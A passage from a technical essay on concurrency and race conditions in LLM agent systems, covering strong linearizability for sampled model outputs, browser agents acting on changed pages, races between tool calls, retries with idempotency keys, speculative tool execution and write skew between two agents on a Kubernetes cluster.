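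It can't do the same for the weak scheduler. In the counterexample, each of n components picks one of √n shared counters at random, adds 1, records the counter's previous value and then subtracts 1. Only slightly more than √n components may be active at once. With atomic counters, the expected value that any component records stays below a constant, however large n is. With counters built from reads, writes and a primitive similar to compare-and-set, a weak scheduler can make it grow in proportion to √n. An atomic operation finishes before the scheduler can react to the component's choice of counter. The first internal step of a built operation reveals that choice, so the scheduler can react before the operation finishes.

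It is therefore safer to prove a probability bound against the strong scheduler from the start. For a language model, this still assumes that nobody can predict future samples. If another component knows the random seed, it may be able to predict them, and the scheduler is then closer to the offline one.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, by Attiya and Enea, extends the result from probabilities to hyperproperties in general, including secrecy. It defines strong observational refinement, which requires that for every scheduler of a program with the real object, some scheduler with the abstract object produces the same set of observations. The paper proves this equivalent to forward simulation, which matches each step of the real object to steps of the abstract one without looking ahead.

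Ordinary linearizability can also be expressed as a forward simulation, but towards a different object. In *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct an object that records an order of operations and may choose a new order each time another operation takes effect, provided that earlier operations keep their return values. A concurrent object is linearizable exactly when the constructed object can simulate it. Strong linearizability removes the freedom to revise the order.

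### What this means for a sampling model

A proof based on arbitrary return values does not give probabilities. To show that an agent fails in at most 1% of runs, we can instead keep the model's real distribution. The theorems then apply if we treat sampling as the agent's own random choice and the store as a deterministic shared object.

Worst-case claims remain true when we replace an atomic store with a linearizable one. If an agent using the atomic store never books a flight for the wrong date, it never will using the linearizable one. But a claim that the agent books the wrong date in 1% of runs may no longer be true after the replacement.

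*Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Ben Shimon, Lahav and Shoham, 2024) uses a simple register to show why linearizability is not enough for sampling. The register's read operation loads the stored value twice and returns either result. This is linearizable because the register did hold each value during the read. In one of the paper's programs, a value read from the register matches a fair coin toss with probability 1/2 if the register is atomic. With the double load, the worst-case scheduler makes them match every time by letting the read load both possible values before the toss and picking between them afterwards.

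For example, an agent might work through files 1 to 100, writing each file's number to a shared register in turn. Its model then picks one file for review, and each file has a 1% chance of being picked. A second agent reads the register once during this process and cancels the review of the file whose number it reads. The review fails if that is the file the model picked.

With an atomic register, this happens in 1% of runs. If the read comes before the model's choice, its result is already fixed. If it comes afterwards, it returns 100, which the model picks 1% of the time. But a read that loads the register k times and may return any of the results can have k different numbers available when the model chooses. This raises the worst-case failure rate to k%, which is 2% for a double load and 100% for a hundred loads.

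This example applies the theory to an invented agent and does not measure real language models. Real delays are not usually adversarial, so the actual rate may stay close to 1%. But timing does depend on what the model samples, because a longer answer takes longer to generate and the answer determines which tools run next. The three-bit register also shows that an average can shift even when the schedule does not depend on the random choices.

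The risk is most concrete for replicated stores, which keep copies of the data on several machines. In ABD, a well-known design, a reader asks all the machines for their latest value, waits for a majority to reply and uses the newest value. Ben Shimon and colleagues show that with three or more machines, the order in which replies arrive gives the scheduler the same power as the double load. An agent that fails in 1% of test runs with a database on one machine may fail at a different rate with a replicated database, even if both databases are linearizable and the model is the same.

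### Keeping a probability bound

The simplest solution is a strongly linearizable store. Putting one lock around an ordinary sequential object is enough, according to Golab and colleagues, as is any design in which each operation takes effect at a fixed line of its code. Any object also has a strongly linearizable version built from compare-and-set. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (2025) notes that many common objects have no such version built only from weaker primitives such as reads, writes and swaps, even where a linearizable one exists.

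The double-read snapshot scan, for example, does not meet the stronger condition that sampling needs. It gives the model a consistent set of files, but later events can affect when it finishes, so a scheduler can influence which version it returns. Attiya and Enea suggest reasoning about it with a simpler scan that takes several instantaneous snapshots and returns any one of them. A probability bound proved with the simpler scan also holds for the double-read scan.

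Another option is to let pending operations finish before the model samples. In one program that Ben Shimon and colleagues study, both writes finish before the coin toss, and the probability stays at 1/2 for all four registers they compare, including ABD. They warn that some other linearizable registers can still violate the bound.

*Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) reduces the scheduler's influence by adding randomness to the store itself. In ABD, an operation's place in the order is settled once it has collected values from the other machines. The paper's version repeats this first phase k times and uses one of the results, chosen at random. The scheduler can make some of the k results depend on a later coin toss, but it can't control which one the store uses.

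Let p_atomic be the worst-case probability of a bad outcome with atomic objects, p_original the probability with the original linearizable ones, and p_k the probability with k repetitions. For n components that make at most r random choices in total,

p_k ≤ p_atomic + [1 − (max(0, k − r) / k)ⁿ⁻¹] × (p_original − p_atomic).

The example has three components and one coin toss, and the bad outcome is that the program runs forever. The probability of that outcome is at most 1/2 with atomic registers but 1 with ABD. Repeating the phase twice lowers the bound for ABD to 7/8, ten repetitions lower it to about 0.60, and a hundred to about 0.51.

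For agents, r is likely to be much larger. If we count each model call as one random choice, a run with 200 calls has r = 200, and the formula gives no improvement until k exceeds 200. Even with two components, repeating every read and write 2,000 times would still leave up to a tenth of the gap between p_original and p_atomic. A store with a single lock is usually more practical.

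## Browser agents whose page changes while the model thinks

A web page is shared state that a browser agent can read but usually cannot lock. On the Forbes homepage, an agent may see an ordinary reading view and decide to click on an article. While the model is working, an advertisement loads and covers part of the area the agent has chosen. The click lands on the advertisement, and the browser opens the advertiser's page. Jiang and colleagues use this example to show that a page can redirect an agent even if nobody has tampered with the agent or the browser.

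### The window between check and use

The window between check and use runs from t_c, when the agent observes the page, to t_u, when its action arrives. Let s_c and s_u be the states of the page at those two times, and let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. Jiang and colleagues count a step as vulnerable if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In the Forbes example, a is a click at a fixed point on the screen. Bind(a, s_c) is the article link, and Bind(a, s_u) is the advertisement. The second inequality implies the first, so only a change in the action's target matters, however much else on the page changes.

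As in the flight example, the model call by itself is still atomic, but "the article link is at this point" is not a stable fact. A proof that allows the model to return any coordinates is still wrong if it assumes that a particular element lies under them.

One fix is to check the effects of a click without assuming anything about its target. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks a browser agent's network requests rather than its clicks, since any change on a site's servers has to arrive in a request. A rule such as "send nothing to sites outside this list" can then hold whatever element the click lands on, but it would not stop the agent from buying the wrong item at an approved shop.

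*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action (range 3.18 to 13.23) on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Screens often change in that time even without an attacker. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) classed 17.4% of one agent's steps on 100 OSWorld tasks as stale, meaning that the screen had invalidated the action before it arrived. Their system cut this to 8.3%, but task success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs. Many stale actions on this fairly static benchmark therefore seem to do little lasting harm.

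### What DynWeb tests

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to test what happens when a change does matter. It has nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule, and the evaluation adds five live websites: eBay and Amazon, with their rotating promotions; Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, with their changing prices; and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. Each case has a test of the outcome, such as whether the agent opened the advertisement it was told to open. On the live sites, people also watched the runs and inspected the results.

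The researchers ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases:

| What changes | Example | Cases | Failures across ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | The agent must open advertisement A, but the carousel moves on to B | 5 | 35 of 50 |
| The data | The agent may buy a ticket for up to $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 | 7 | 70 of 70 |
| What is still valid | The agent must log in with a one-time code, but the code expires | 2 | 20 of 20 |

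Seven agents failed every case: Anthropic's computer-use-demo, OpenAI's openai-cua-sample-app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S and Midscene. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five interface cases and failed the remaining nine.

These three agents act on page elements instead of screen coordinates. If an advertisement pushes a button down the page, the agent's click still reaches it. If the button has gone, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks by coordinates, so it failed along with the agents that rely on screenshots.

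Browser automation software can add further protection. Playwright, a widely used automation library, delays a click until its target is visible, enabled, still for two consecutive animation frames and not covered by another element, according to its *Auto-waiting* documentation. None of these checks covers the price. In the ticket case, the agent clicks the right button for a reason that is no longer true, just as the flight agent booked the old date. Bind captures this failure only if it includes the price on which the agent based its decision as well as the button.

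The failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because the constructed pages are scheduled to change while the agent is planning. Some live cases are nearly as strict. For example, an agent that must report a share price that changes every few seconds will fail whenever its answer takes longer than that.

### Pre-execution validation

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, checks for changes just before the agent acts:

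1. When the agent observes the page, the scaffold attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. MutationObserver records added or removed elements, new text and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's address. ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The monitors keep recording while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, the scaffold checks both records.
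4. If they are empty, it performs the action. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this validation check to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Every case failed without the check, and none failed with it. Warning the model about page updates in the system prompt made no difference, because it still chose its action from the old observation. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per round, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

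That perfect score means the agent took no wrong actions, not that it completed its tasks. If a login code expires and the scaffold cancels the submission, the agent has avoided an error but hasn't logged in. Validation helps with the safety property "never act on a changed page" but not with the liveness property "eventually log in".

The design also leaves about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action because, unlike compare-and-set, it performs them as two separate operations. The monitors deliver their records with a slight delay, so the check can miss a very recent change. Suppose that planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, with every duration equally likely. A page update at a fixed time then has at most a 0.13/5 chance, or 2.6%, of landing in the gap. In stress tests with deliberately timed updates, the researchers counted 2 failures in 1,000 trials with one timing strategy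 and 3 in 1,000 with another. These rates are low, but a proof that the agent never acts on a changed page would still be invalid.

The check also detects changes only in what it inspects. Xu's similar defence for desktop agents compares screenshots and the list of open windows. It detected all 180 attacks that used notifications or other windows, but almost none that altered a web page without changing its appearance. Conversely, a monitor inside the page cannot detect a window that another application opens on top of the browser.

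### Why the page cannot be locked

A lock can't reliably keep a page unchanged while the model runs, because it works only if everything that changes the page takes the lock. The site's own scripts, its timers and its advertisers' servers can all change the page, and they don't coordinate with the agent. Browsers treat the agent as another source of clicks and give it no general way to pause a page.

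Pausing the page while the model thinks would not stop the price, the stock level or the validity of a login code from changing, because the site's servers store them and the page only displays a copy. If the last ticket sells before the page refreshes, the monitors record no change and the agent still tries to buy it.

A browser can narrow the gap further than an outside program can. Just before an action, agent code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, synchronously compares the page with the content the agent last observed. Chromium ends the request if this check fails. According to the code comments, the live browser state cannot change between the check and the start of the action. The action itself still takes time, and the browser does not control the site's servers.

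Jiang and colleagues suggest two additions to browsers. One would briefly freeze a small part of the page, such as the area around a button. The other would let the agent submit an action with a precondition, and the browser would act only if the precondition still held. The second addition would work like a compare-and-set operation for clicks, but it too would cover only the page.

The site's owner has to help with facts on the server. Google (2026) opened a trial in Chrome 149 of WebMCP, which lets site owners declare tools for agents to use instead of buttons and forms. A shop could offer a tool that takes a maximum price and buys the ticket only if the current price is no higher. WebMCP alone doesn't make such a tool atomic, so the shop's server would have to check the price and record the sale in one operation.

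### When the check keeps failing

Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, and a strict validator cancels actions on all of them. Su and colleagues tried Xu's method on DynaCU-Bench, a set of tasks with moving pages, and let the agent choose again whenever the check failed. The success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. These drops are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the researchers traced the decline to pixel comparison, which cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affects the click.

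Their alternative, NightWatch, uses a small model to monitor the screen. It interrupts the main model when, for example, a new dialog appears, and cancels an action if its target has disappeared. The success rate rose to 44.2% with the first model and stayed at 34.7% with the second. NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the main model can produce an answer.

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured this limit directly by comparing three responses to a page change while the model is working: keeping the original action, running the model again, and updating only the click position or the typed code. The table shows successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

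| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once and stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again works if the page then stays still. If the page keeps changing, as with a moving balloon, the second answer arrives even later than the first and is also wrong. A compare-and-set loop has the same weakness.

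Updating the action works because the model's decision, "click this balloon", doesn't depend on where the balloon is. After the model answers, ordinary code can look up the balloon's position in about a millisecond, so the position doesn't go stale during the slow model call. Chen and Wang had to write the update code separately for each task, though, and it doesn't help when the decision becomes wrong. In their trading task, the signal reverses from one action to the other, so the agent has to decide again.

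### Races between tool calls

The failures described so far occur within one step of the agent loop, between an observation and the action based on it. A race can also span several steps. For example, an agent may find a free hour in a calendar, read some emails, and then book a meeting in that hour after a colleague has taken it.

Rashidi traces both kinds of race to a system checking something once and then relying on the result indefinitely. Both also have the same form under Lipton reduction, a read and a write of shared data with at least one model call between them. But they need different fixes. Within one step, the scaffold can identify the latest observation as the basis for the action and monitor that page. Across steps, the action may depend on something the agent read ten calls ago, and often only the model's reasoning connects the two. Pre-execution validation doesn't cover this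 case because it detaches its monitors after each action.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied races across steps with TOCTOU-Bench, which contains 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that each need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between the calls. They then tested three defences:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
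- State integrity monitoring asks GPT-4o in advance which pairs of tools are risky, then stops the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. It sees only the tools' descriptions, not what the user asked for.
- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model no longer has to think between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

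With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five. Both percentages are probably too low because the combined test relied on the monitor to detect vulnerabilities, and the monitor misses most of the cases people find by hand.

Tool fusing has a clearer effect, but it works only if ordinary code can derive the second call's input from the first call's result. Although Lilienthal and Hong describe fused tools as atomic, the two calls were still an average of 0.08 seconds apart in the combined test. Another program can change the data between them unless the service runs both calls as a single transaction.

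## Tools and messages that act before the model has finished answering

In the browser examples, pages changed during a model call, but the prompt stayed fixed and the agent did nothing until the scaffold had the answer. Many current services let the model act earlier. According to OpenAI's API reference, a model can call tools "while generating a response", including tools connected to outside systems such as Google Drive. A single request can then read shared state, change it and read it again before the scaffold receives the complete answer. This violates two of the conditions for treating a call as one step, that its inputs stay fixed and that its only effect is the value it returns.

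### Tools that the provider runs

Anthropic's *Server tools* describes web search and other tools that run on Anthropic's servers. The model requests a search, the server adds the results to the context, and the model continues, all within one request. In this timeline and the ones below, capitals mark access to shared state:

```
send prompt > generate > READ search results > generate
  > READ web page > generate > receive answer
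```

If the page changes between the two reads, the model may combine an old search result with the updated page. The scaffold can't check anything in between.

A tool may also run later than the response that requests it. If the model asks for one of Anthropic's tools and one of the scaffold's own tools together, the API returns immediately without running Anthropic's tool. It runs that tool after the scaffold sends back the other result:

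```
send prompt > generate both requests > receive partial answer
  > scaffold's tool: READ or WRITE > send result
  > Anthropic's tool: READ web page > generate > receive answer
```

If the scaffold's tool edits the web page, Anthropic's tool reads the edited version, even though the model requested both at once.

### Programs that call tools

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets the model write a Python program and run it in a sandbox. When the program calls one of the scaffold's tools, it pauses until the scaffold returns the result, then continues without further output from the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature in which the model writes JavaScript, and the program can also call tools in parallel.

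```
send prompt > generate program > READ stock level > program continues
  > WRITE order > program ends > generate > receive answer
```

The program keeps the stock level in a variable, and Anthropic doesn't add intermediate results like this to the model's context. If another component sells the stock before the order goes through, the number that caused the mistake may never appear in that context. As with fused tools, the gap between checking the stock and placing the order is usually shorter, but it still exists.

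### Parallel calls and early starts

A model can also request several tools in one answer. If the scaffold runs them concurrently, their effects can happen in any order:

```
send prompt > generate requests A and B > receive answer
  > A and B: READ or WRITE, in either order
```

The model call is still one step here because the tools run after it, but the proof has to treat A and B as separate components. Order doesn't matter when adding 1 to a counter twice, but it does when renaming a file and editing it under its old name.

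Streaming allows tools to start earlier. The server sends the answer in pieces, so a scaffold can run the first tool request while the model is still generating the rest:

```
send prompt > generate request A
  > A: WRITE, while the model generates the rest > receive answer
```

If a scaffold runs tool calls before the model has finished answering, any check that needs the complete answer comes too late to stop them. Suppose a policy forbids answers that request both sending an email and reading payroll data. If the email request comes first, the scaffold may send the email before the payroll request arrives.

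The answer may also fail after a tool has acted. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists refusals and length limits among the ways an answer can end, and recommends retrying on another model after a refusal. If the first model has already sent an email, the second may send it again.

### Results that arrive during a conversation

Voice agents need to keep talking while slow tools run. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives the example of a user who asks for a flight and then asks what time it is in New York:

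```
generate booking request > booking starts in the background
  > generate answer about the time > WRITE booking
  > result enters the context > generate confirmation
```

The scaffold chooses how the model should handle the result. SILENT adds it to the context without a reply, WHEN_IDLE waits until the current exchange has finished, and INTERRUPT cuts that exchange short, so the answer about the time may never reach the user.

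The model occasionally requests the same booking again before the first request returns. Google Cloud suggests ignoring such duplicates while the first request is pending, if the application allows it. This rule could also block a customer who wants a second ticket, and it no longer applies once the model has received the first result.

Whether function calls block by default depends on the product and the model. Google Cloud describes all function calls in its Live API as non-blocking by default, whereas in Google's *Tool use with Live API* developers mark individual functions as non-blocking. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, the newer model gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview always waits for the tool's response. Changing the model in a configuration file can therefore change which interleavings a proof has to cover.

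### Splitting the call into segments

A sound model of such a call splits it at every external event:

M₁; e₁; M₂; e₂; …; eₙ; Mₙ₊₁

Each Mᵢ is a segment of generation with an arbitrary output, and each eᵢ is a tool's access to shared state or the arrival of a message. Other components may act between any two of these steps. For tools that run one at a time, the call becomes this loop, where `yield` again marks a point where others may act:

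```
1  repeat:
2      out = any_value()              # text, tool request or final answer
3      yield
4      if out is a tool request:
5          result = run_tool(out)     # one access to shared state
6          yield
7  until out is the final answer
```

Since a segment's output is arbitrary, the model may request any available tool, with any arguments, any number of times. The proof needs a fact that holds at every yield, however many times the loop runs. A tool that accesses shared state more than once needs its own yields, and a background tool needs to be a separate component. If the provider hides a tool's code, the proof must assume the tool can return anything and change anything it has permission to change. Showing partial text to a user also counts as an external event if the user can react before the answer is complete.

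Some of these calls are still atomic. A segment uses only the agent's own variables, so it is a both-mover in Lipton's sense. If e₁ is the only access to shared state, the call has at most one non-mover, so it fits the pattern for a single atomic step, provided the final segment can always finish. A call with one web search can therefore count as one step, but a call with two generally can't. Using files in a container that only this call uses doesn't count as access to shared state.

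The unsplit model is unsound because it leaves out real behaviour. If another component writes between e₁ and e₂, the proof may not cover the real run, so the subset argument for arbitrary return values no longer works.

### A double booking that the unsplit proof misses

Suppose a company lets the provider call two booking tools during a request:

```
lookup(customer):
    free[customer] = not bookings.contains(customer)   # READ

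book(customer):
    if free[customer]:
        bookings.add(customer)                         # WRITE
        free[customer] = False
```

The `bookings` list is shared, and only `book` can add to it. Each model call has its own `free` table, in which every customer's entry is initially False. We want to prove that no customer ever has two bookings.

If the whole call is one step, the proof works for any model. The model can't book without a successful lookup, and nothing else can change `bookings` between the lookup and the booking. After a booking, `free` becomes False again, so a second attempt to book in the same call fails.

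The split version allows this run with two agents and one customer:

| Step | A's `free` | B's `free` | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A looks up the customer | True | False | 0 |
| B looks up the customer | True | True | 0 |
| A books | False | True | 1 |
| B books | False | False | 2 |

As with the two agents selling seats, four of the six possible orderings give a wrong result, and the unsplit proof covers only the other two. In the split proof, the verifier reports that the assertion "`free` is True, so the customer has no booking" is not stable at the yield.

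The fix is to have `book` call a database operation that checks for an existing booking and adds the customer only if there is none, all in one indivisible step. The property then holds after every step, so the proof no longer has to assume that the model call is atomic. The lookup can still help the model decide what to do, but the property no longer depends on it.

### Workers that read one another's tokens

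Tools usually split a call at a few points, but in the limiting case every token is an external event. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) runs several copies of a model, called workers, on the same problem with a shared key-value cache. Each worker can read the others' tokens as soon as they enter the cache, and the workers are prompted to decide how to collaborate.

Each worker adds to its own part of the cache, so the other parts keep shifting position as they grow. Models with rotary position embeddings mark positions by rotating queries and keys, and attention depends only on the difference between the two rotations. For a query q at position i and a key k at position j,

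⟨ρ(q, i), ρ(k, j)⟩ = ⟨ρ(q, i − j), k⟩,

where ρ is the rotation. The engine can therefore leave the stored keys alone and rotate only the new queries.

The researchers tested the system on 817 difficult mathematics problems, among other benchmarks. QwQ-32B was more accurate with several workers than with one for the same number of consecutive forward passes (each pass generates one token per worker). Generating 8,192 tokens took 417 seconds with one worker, 228 with two and 121 with four. Most of the other models also improved, but the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and, to a lesser extent, the 4-billion-parameter one went off task.

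In another test, GPT-4o rated how well pairs of workers collaborated. Pairs that saw each other's tokens immediately scored higher than pairs that saw only each other's finished paragraphs. Paragraph-level sharing would be easier to verify because the proof could treat each paragraph as one segment, but it appears to weaken the collaboration.

Some of these runs can't be reproduced by making complete calls one after another, in any order. Suppose A's third token depends on B's second, and B's third depends on A's second. If A had finished before B started, A couldn't have read B's second token, and if B had finished first, it couldn't have read A's. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting memory as "not equivalent to any sequential inference".

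The group as a whole can still be atomic if only its workers can access the shared cache and they use no tools, because other components can then read only the prompt and the final answer. A proof can therefore treat the group as one model call with an arbitrary return value. Unlike this cache, a prefix cache shared by unrelated users is supposed to leave each user's answers unchanged.

Yakushev and colleagues extend the design to inputs that arrive while the model is reasoning. One of their agents watches a live system log for problems such as memory leaks. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it solved 19 of 34 tasks and answered, on average, after 55% of the log had arrived. A sequential agent that could also answer early solved 16 and answered after 59% on average, and one that waited for the whole log solved 21. Each new log entry is an external event, so a proof would have to split the reasoning at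 each entry. The researchers also warn that such an agent may take a harmful action before a slower monitoring process can stop it.

### When a failed call may have succeeded

A timeout means only that the scaffold stopped waiting. The tool may have finished, may never have received the request, or may still act. In linearizability terms, the operation is pending and can take effect after the timeout error. Cancelling a request creates the same uncertainty, because it doesn't undo writes that have already happened.

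When a program that Claude writes calls a tool and the scaffold takes more than about four minutes to return the result, the program receives a timeout error. According to Anthropic, the model typically tries again, so a refund that takes five minutes to process could go out twice.

Even with compare-and-set, an agent can't tell whether its change took effect if the reply gets lost. Suppose a booking agent changes the seat count from 5 to 4 but never receives the confirmation. It tries the same change again, fails because the count is now 4, and starts over. It then changes the count from 4 to 3 and issues one ticket, so the count has dropped by two for a single ticket.

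Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, study four kinds of failure:

- An action happens, but the reply times out.
- An action happens, but a later read doesn't show it yet.
- Only part of an action happens.
- An action fails because another component has changed the data.

Their wrapper checks the outside state before retrying an action. Each action has a postcondition, such as "the invoice row exists and has the right amount", and a read-only check of that condition returns true, false or unknown. The wrapper retries only if the check returns false. It also sends an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and apply it only once.

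The check alone isn't enough, because the first request may still be on its way:

| Event | Messages sent without a key | Messages sent with a key |
|---|---|---|
| The first request times out | 0 | 0 |
| The check finds no message | 0 | 0 |
| The retry arrives | 1 | 1 |
| The first request arrives late | 2 | 1 |

The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the high fault level, each kind of failure had a probability between 10% and 35%. They ran each combination 25 times:

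| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates: direct retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Success: direct retry | Success: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

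The reduction in duplicates is large, but the comparison somewhat favors the wrapper, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. The success rates can also include runs that sent two welcome messages. The customer task calls for exactly one, but the paper's success condition checks only the account's status and activation date.

In a separate test of the customer task, direct retry succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Checking without retrying succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check. The wrapper can still fail if the check reads old data.

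The paper computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time interval. The wrapper reuses the key for its own retries, but if the model requests the same action again in the next interval, the key changes and the service may repeat the action. Two intentional, identical payments within one interval would share a key, so the service may skip the second. It is safer for the scaffold to assign a permanent identifier to each intended action and store it before the first attempt.

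### Running tools on a guess

A scaffold can also save time by guessing the model's next tool request and running it early. *SPORK* (2026) uses the model itself to predict the request before the model has finished writing it. In *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), the agent reuses the early result if the guess exactly matches the real request.

Even when the predicted call exactly matches the one the model makes, the result may be out of date. Suppose the scaffold predicts that the model will request a price, reads it early, and caches the result, $500. Another agent then changes the price to $700 before the model requests it. A linearizable store must return $700, because the change finished before the request began. The scaffold returns the cached $500, so the store and cache together are no longer linearizable.

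Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, address this by running each guess in a private copy of the workspace. They record which files the tool reads and what it changes, and accept the result only if it passes four checks:

1. The guess matches the model's actual request.
2. Everything the tool read is still current.
3. The recorded output is intact and contains no unpredictable parts, such as the time of day.
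4. The tool's changes can still be applied to the real workspace.

If any check fails, the system discards the copy and runs the tool normally. The second check resembles the comparison in compare-and-set, but covers every file the tool read. It relies on the tool producing the same result when it reads the same data again. In the experiments, each task had its own workspace. If several agents shared a workspace, the checks and the update would have to run as one indivisible operation.

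The system accepted about 42% of its guesses. It was 1.31 times as fast as the ordinary agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and both agents solved an average of 41.7% of the tasks. On two other benchmarks, it was 1.35 and 1.27 times as fast. The researchers found no wrongly accepted results in 4,010 sampled records, which puts the error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, and the system caught them all.

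A discarded guess is harmless only if it has no effect outside its private copy. A proof can then treat it as a step that does nothing, like a failed pass through the compare-and-set loop. Yu and colleagues block network messages from guessed actions, and wait for the model's actual request before running anything irreversible or impossible to trace. Even reading can have outside effects. A guessed web search reveals its query to the search company, and opening a single-use link uses it up, even if the agent discards the result.

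*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a small model draft and run a whole chain of actions on an isolated copy. If the large model's next request matches the first action, the system accepts the rest of the chain too. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the system took 44.9% less time than running the actions one by one, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

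The large model didn't choose those later actions, but a proof that allows arbitrary return values doesn't depend on which model chose them. The proof does require the scaffold to apply its usual checks to every action in the chain, including those it accepts without calling the large model.

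## Two agents repairing one Kubernetes cluster

Even when every model call is atomic, two agents can leave a shared system in a state they could not have reached by working one after the other. Lyu and colleagues recorded this happening on a live Kubernetes cluster while testing CoAgent, their software for coordinating agents.

### A canary on the wrong image

Kubernetes runs programs from container images, which package a program with everything it needs. A deployment specifies which image to run and how many copies. Before the run, a faulty update had put a bad image on three deployments, geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial deployment that would later take a small share of live traffic. B was told to read geo's current image and create `geo-canary` with the same image but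 no copies running yet.

| Time | Event | Image of geo | Image of geo-canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place | bad | – |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | bad | – |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | bad | – |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary with the image it read | bad | bad |
| 8.2 s | A restores the right image on its three deployments | good | bad |

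Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the incident. No alarm went off, because a deployment with no running copies can't fail until a release sends traffic to it.

If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four bad deployments and repaired them all. Either order leaves the canary with the good image, so the real outcome matches neither. As with the flight booking, faster models would not rule this out.

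### Why separate writes are not enough

The conflict between these two agents lies in what they read. They already changed different things, which is a common precaution, since A changed three existing deployments and B only created a new one.

The same thing happens in code. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that sees no uses of a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a use. The agents edit different files and the changes merge cleanly, but the program is broken. Database researchers call this write skew. Giving each coding agent its own copy of the files doesn't prevent it, and a live cluster usually can't be copied.

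What the cluster run lacks is serializability. A concurrent run is serializable if there is some order of the agents, one after another, in which

1. every read would have returned the same value, and
2. every object would have ended in the same state.

Linearizability concerns single operations, whereas serializability covers each agent's whole task. The order need not be the one in which the agents started.

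Trying every order soon becomes impractical, so databases use a precedence graph. It has one node per agent. An edge runs from X to Y if X used an object before Y did and at least one of them changed it. If the graph has no cycle, the run is serializable, and any order that follows the edges will do. For the cluster, the graph is:

```
     A listed the deployments before B added geo-canary
  A ---------------------------------------------------> B
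  A <--------------------------------------------------- B
     B read geo's image before A replaced it
```

The first edge requires A to come before B, and the second requires B to come before A, so the graph has a cycle. The graph test is stricter than the definition of serializability, so a cycle doesn't always mean that a run isn't serializable. This run isn't, because we have already checked both orders and neither matches it.

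The upper edge exists only if A's listing counts as a read of the whole set of deployments, including any that don't exist yet. Software that recorded only the deployments that the listing returned would not detect a conflict when B created a new one.

### Locking and retrying for minutes

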